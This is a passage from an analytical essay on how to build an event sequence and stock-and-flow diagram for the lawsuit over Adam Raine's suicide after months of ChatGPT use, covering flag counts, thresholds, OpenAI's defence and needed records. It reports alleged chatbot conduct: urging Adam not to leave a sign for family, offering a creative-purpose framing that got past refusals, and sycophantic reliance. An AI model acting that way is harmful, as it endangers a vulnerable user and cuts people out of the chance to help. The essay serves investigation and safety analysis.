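The largest gap in the sequence is January and February, for which it records almost nothing. The complaint dates the start of the conversations about methods to around January, while Fortune (2025) reports that Adam asked about them in December. The complaint then quotes no dated message until 10 March. If harm was accumulating, much of it presumably did so in these weeks.

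The family's track also has little in it, for two reasons. Adam's parents learned what he was telling ChatGPT only when they searched his devices after he died. Their lawyers wrote the document, and had no reason to list warning signs the family might have seen at home. The entry for 24 March is based on a message Adam typed to ChatGPT, so readers cannot tell from it what his mother could have seen.

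Over the whole period, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. Of the flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. By the end, Adam and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 650 messages on some days.

### Checking the rates

The weekly rates and the total are hard to reconcile. If the flags had risen steadily by one a week, from two in the first week of December to twenty in the week Adam died, they would add up to about 210, well short of 377. Either the number rose far above twenty in some weeks, perhaps in late March, or many flags came before December, or the two figures count different things. An investigator with the count for every week could tell which, and could also see how the flags changed between the first and last weeks, which is the part of the curve that matters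 most.

It is also unclear when the flags were generated. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems analysed every message as it arrived. However, the family filed it before they could have obtained much from OpenAI's internal records, and any developer can run text through the company's moderation tool. If the scores came from running the transcript through that tool after the death, they would show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what information it had at the time. The sequence needs a separate entry for each.

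ChatGPT may have kept bringing up suicide, as the family's lawyers argue, but the ratio of 1,275 to 213 is weaker evidence of this than it looks. A chatbot's replies are usually much longer than a teenager's messages, and a reply that gives the number of a suicide prevention line also mentions suicide, so the count mixes encouragement with attempts to help. A figure in a newer case has the same weakness. Charbel Habib, whose fifteen-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026, told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. Whether that is a lot depends on how long the sessions were and who raised the words first.

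### OpenAI's answer and the state of the suit

When the family sued, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters the company was saddened by the death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). The company published its admission about safeguards in long conversations the same day. It also said that GPT-5, released earlier that month, had made progress on sycophancy and emotional reliance.

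OpenAI took a firmer position in its formal answer in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had broken the terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

These points belong in the sequence too. The referrals to help would be an interval in ChatGPT's track, and their timing would matter, since a hundred referrals in December and none in April would mean something quite different from the reverse. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts belong at the start of his track. The complaint supports OpenAI on this point, because it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about eleven. The claim that he got around the safeguards is harder to place. He did sometimes overcome a refusal by claiming a creative purpose,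 but the family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT had offered him that explanation first. Determining who suggested it would require the full transcript, in order.

The case has not reached a jury. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge joined thirteen cases against OpenAI, including this one, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and Swift expected the litigation to last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side.

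By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, including the Habib family's, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues, as Character Technologies did in Sewell Setzer's case, that its chatbot is a service, not a product. The court could spend a long time on that question before anyone weighs the evidence on causation.

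### What the sequence captures

Even with these gaps, the sequence puts events in order, which a summary of the case can't do, and the order limits what anyone can claim. For example, in results OpenAI published in August 2025, GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions and 73.5% when the test used several turns. The family's lawyers treat the difference as proof that the earlier testing was inadequate. It may be, but OpenAI published the lower score four months after Adam died. To show that the company knew before then, an investigator would need to find out when OpenAI first ran the multi-turn test.

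The order in the log is not always the order in the person's life. Adam first mentioned suicide to ChatGPT in December 2024, after about three months of ordinary use. Someone who read only the table could conclude that his suicidal thoughts began after he started using the chatbot, but his own later message contradicts that. A well-worded row would give the date as when he told the chatbot about the thoughts.

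The rate of flagged messages shows changes that can't be seen in any single message. A flagged message from December might read much like one from April, but an increase from two or three a week to more than twenty is a clear sign of trouble. A company could act on that increase without deciding what any one message meant.

The rows for missed interventions are the most useful, and the one for 27 March is the strongest in the case. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room for somebody to find, so that they would try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." He had by then told it about three attempts. Adam had proposed the intervention himself, so an investigator doesn't have to invent a better reply. ChatGPT only had to agree with him and urge him to tell someone that night. Nobody can know whether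 he would have followed that advice, or whether it would have saved him. But the reply was unsafe under any interpretation, and this row meets every condition for a missed intervention, because the chatbot had the information and could have answered differently.

The complaint against OpenAI points out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, and argues that the company could have ended conversations about suicide in the same way. This shows that OpenAI could block a reply, but not that blocking would have been the right response to a suicidal boy, since an abrupt refusal can do harm. An entry that reads "did not alert a parent" or "did not pass the case to a trained person" is easier to defend than "did not end the conversation".

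Company decisions have dates too, and these are often the easiest rows to verify. The release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before a Google launch, is on the public record. The complaint alleges that Altman moved the release forward to get ahead of Google and overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. It also alleges that the model's rules conflicted, telling it to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume good intentions and not to ask users what they meant. Because such a rule applied to every conversation, it would be a long interval in the company's track, starting on the day it was adopted, rather than an event.

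### What the sequence misses

The table cannot show how much earlier replies still mattered. It can list the 1,275 mentions of suicide, but a mention in December counts the same as one on 10 April. Some may have had no effect, and one may have stayed with him for months. Adding more entries does not help, because even a list of every message would not show how strongly each one affected him.

The table also puts Adam's rising hours on ChatGPT beside the rising number of flagged messages without showing whether either affected the other. He may have used ChatGPT more because he was more distressed, or become more distressed because he used it more, or both. Monthly entries can't separate these possibilities. Daily entries might help, and with message-level data, a fitted model like Mehta and colleagues' can at least estimate which side's messages predict the other's, though that doesn't establish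 cause.

The third problem is that the date of the warning depends on the threshold chosen. Take the steady climb imagined earlier, with two flagged messages in the first week of December and one more each week. Adam reaches a limit of five a week in the week of 22 December, a limit of ten in the last week of January, and a limit of twenty in the week he died. Someone could therefore use the same data to argue that OpenAI had months of warning, by choosing five, or that it had none, by choosing twenty. The confidence scores leave a similar choice, because the system flagged 377 messages in total, but only 23 with confidence above 90%.

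Hindsight makes this worse. An investigator who knows the outcome will look for a line that the person crossed shortly before it, and will nearly always find one. Brower's row on the 34 consultations has this problem. Beside it, Brower asks whether there is a limit on consultations that would trigger a sailor's discharge. Thirty-four looks like a warning now, but other sailors may have had as many consultations and recovered, possibly because of them. A limit would also have given sailors a reason to avoid doctors.

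The best thresholds are ones that someone wrote down before the loss, such as the score at which the company's own system flagged a message, or a clinical rule that a reported suicide attempt calls for urgent help. Adam's report of 22 March met that clinical rule without anyone having to choose a number. An investigator who has to propose a new threshold should say so in the row, give the dates for a lower and a higher limit as well, and apply the same limit to users who came to no harm. The December date means very little if one user in fifty crosses five flags a week and is fine, but it means a lot if hardly anyone does.

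A threshold row can still be useful, but it can support a finding that someone failed to act on a limit only if that limit existed at the time. If the limit was chosen afterwards, the row can only support a recommendation for the future.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation tool scored the final picture Adam sent at 0% for self-harm risk, although he had told ChatGPT about four attempts by then. A sequence made only of the company's flags would have recorded nothing at the most dangerous moment. He had also told ChatGPT of a date in August, so anyone relying on his stated plan would have thought there were months left.

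### A diagram for the slow part

What the table leaves out can go in a stock-and-flow diagram, drawn at step 8 of CAST, which deals with change over time. A small one for a case like Adam's might look like this:

```
 new strain =====> [ DISTRESS ] =====> recovery
                     |      ^
      longer use of  |      |  less sleep, less time with
      the chatbot    |      |  people: recovery slows
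                     v      |
             [ RELIANCE ON THE CHATBOT ]

 flagged    =====> [ UNANSWERED WARNINGS ] =====> someone acts:
 messages                                         recovery speeds up
```

The boxes are stocks, the double arrows are flows, and the single arrows show one thing affecting another. The two stocks at the top form a reinforcing loop. The company's stock of warnings at the bottom should form a balancing loop, because a growing number of warnings should prompt somebody to help. According to the complaint, two or three messages were flagged each week at first and more than twenty a week later, but nobody acted on them, and the stock stood at 377 on the day Adam died.

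An invented example shows why the upper half is worth drawing. Suppose strain adds one unit to a person's distress each week, and the person recovers from a fifth of the total each week. Distress then levels off at five units. If late nights with a chatbot halve the recovery to a tenth a week, distress starts rising toward ten units, although the weekly strain is the same and the chatbot's replies are no worse. Distress takes about 22 weeks to reach 9.5 units.

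That delay is a problem for anyone who starts from the loss and works backwards. If the person died in April, the change that mattered could have happened in November, in a week with nothing unusual in the log. An event chain would link the death to something in April. The diagram at least gives the investigator a reason to look five months earlier for a change in how much the person slept or saw other people.

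A prior vulnerability can also be included, as the level of the stock on the first day. If Adam had been having suicidal thoughts since he was eleven, his distress was already above zero in September 2024. With the same strain and the same recovery, someone who starts at a higher level will reach a dangerous one sooner. One diagram can therefore include both OpenAI's point about his history and the family's point about the chatbot, leaving the sizes of the stocks and flows in dispute.

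The table and the diagram depend on each other. Interval rows supply the rates, and threshold rows mark levels that somebody thought important. Each missed intervention is a place where a balancing loop should have run. Many of the dated events, such as a school holiday or a new model, changed a flow. After drawing the diagram, the analyst will usually need to go back to the sequence and look for rows that nobody thought to collect.

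The analysis may also need a diagram of the company. If the allegations about GPT-4o are right, OpenAI shortened its safety testing to meet a launch date, then had to deal with faults in a product that many people were already using. That looks a little like the shipyard's capability trap, where putting off work under pressure later created more pressure. Outsiders haven't seen the internal records needed to tell whether it was one.

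The main weakness of such diagrams is that they are too easy to draw. Nearly any arrow between distress, sleep and a chatbot seems plausible, and a model without measured rates is hard to disprove. Brower's model and the one above both have this weakness. An investigator can address it by putting the evidence beside each arrow. For Adam, the evidence that his use grew is strong if OpenAI's logs confirm the counts. His sessions often ran past two in the morning, which is some evidence of lost sleep. The family's evidence that he spent less time with other people is mostly what he and ChatGPT wrote to each other. The only evidence for the most important arrow, from all of this to his distress, is the order of events and his own words, so an investigator should draw it with a dotted line.

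### The records an investigator needs

Most of the gaps described above come from missing records. For a chatbot case, the list of records to request is fairly short, but each item has a problem that is easy to miss.

| Record | What it supplies | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, with the time of every message | Order, rates and exact wording | Deleted chats, edited or regenerated replies, and time when the chat was open but idle |
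| Memory contents as they stood on each date | What the chatbot carried into new conversations | The last version may have overwritten earlier ones |
| Model versions and standing instructions | Whether the chatbot changed during the period | One model name can cover different behaviour |
| Internal flags, with scores, times and any action taken | What the company could have known, and what it did | Scores that someone computed after the death |
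| Test results and release decisions | Dated company rows | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Medical, school and phone records | The user's state outside the chat | Gaps, and the privacy of the user and the family |

An investigator is most likely to overlook ChatGPT's memory. According to the complaint, it held Adam's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". If OpenAI can show the day each was stored, the analyst can revise every later row in ChatGPT's track to show that the product had that fact available in any new conversation. Without the dates, the analyst can't tell which of these facts ChatGPT had when it replied in January.

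Model versions matter for the same reason. Seven months is long enough for a company to change a product several times. If ChatGPT's replies became worse in a particular week, the cause could be the growing conversation or an update, and the transcript alone would not show which. An investigator who has the old versions could also replay the conversation through them, as Moore and colleagues did, to see how likely a bad reply was.

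All this evidence is hard to get. When an airliner crashes, a government board can take the flight recorders. Families in these cases have had to search a dead child's phone and then sue for the rest. The Habibs heard nothing for three months while Lebanese police examined their son's devices. The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco should help, since the lawyers can share the evidence OpenAI hands over, but a settlement could keep most of it private, as happened in Sewell's case.

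The hardest records to obtain will be those of users other than the person who died. To test a threshold, an investigator needs to know how many other users crossed it and were fine, and those users have a strong claim to be left alone. OpenAI could count them itself without releasing any messages. Given a proposed threshold, such as ten flagged messages in a week, it could report how many accounts met it in March 2025 and how many of those it later had reason to worry about. An outside auditor would need to check the count, since the company has an interest in the result.
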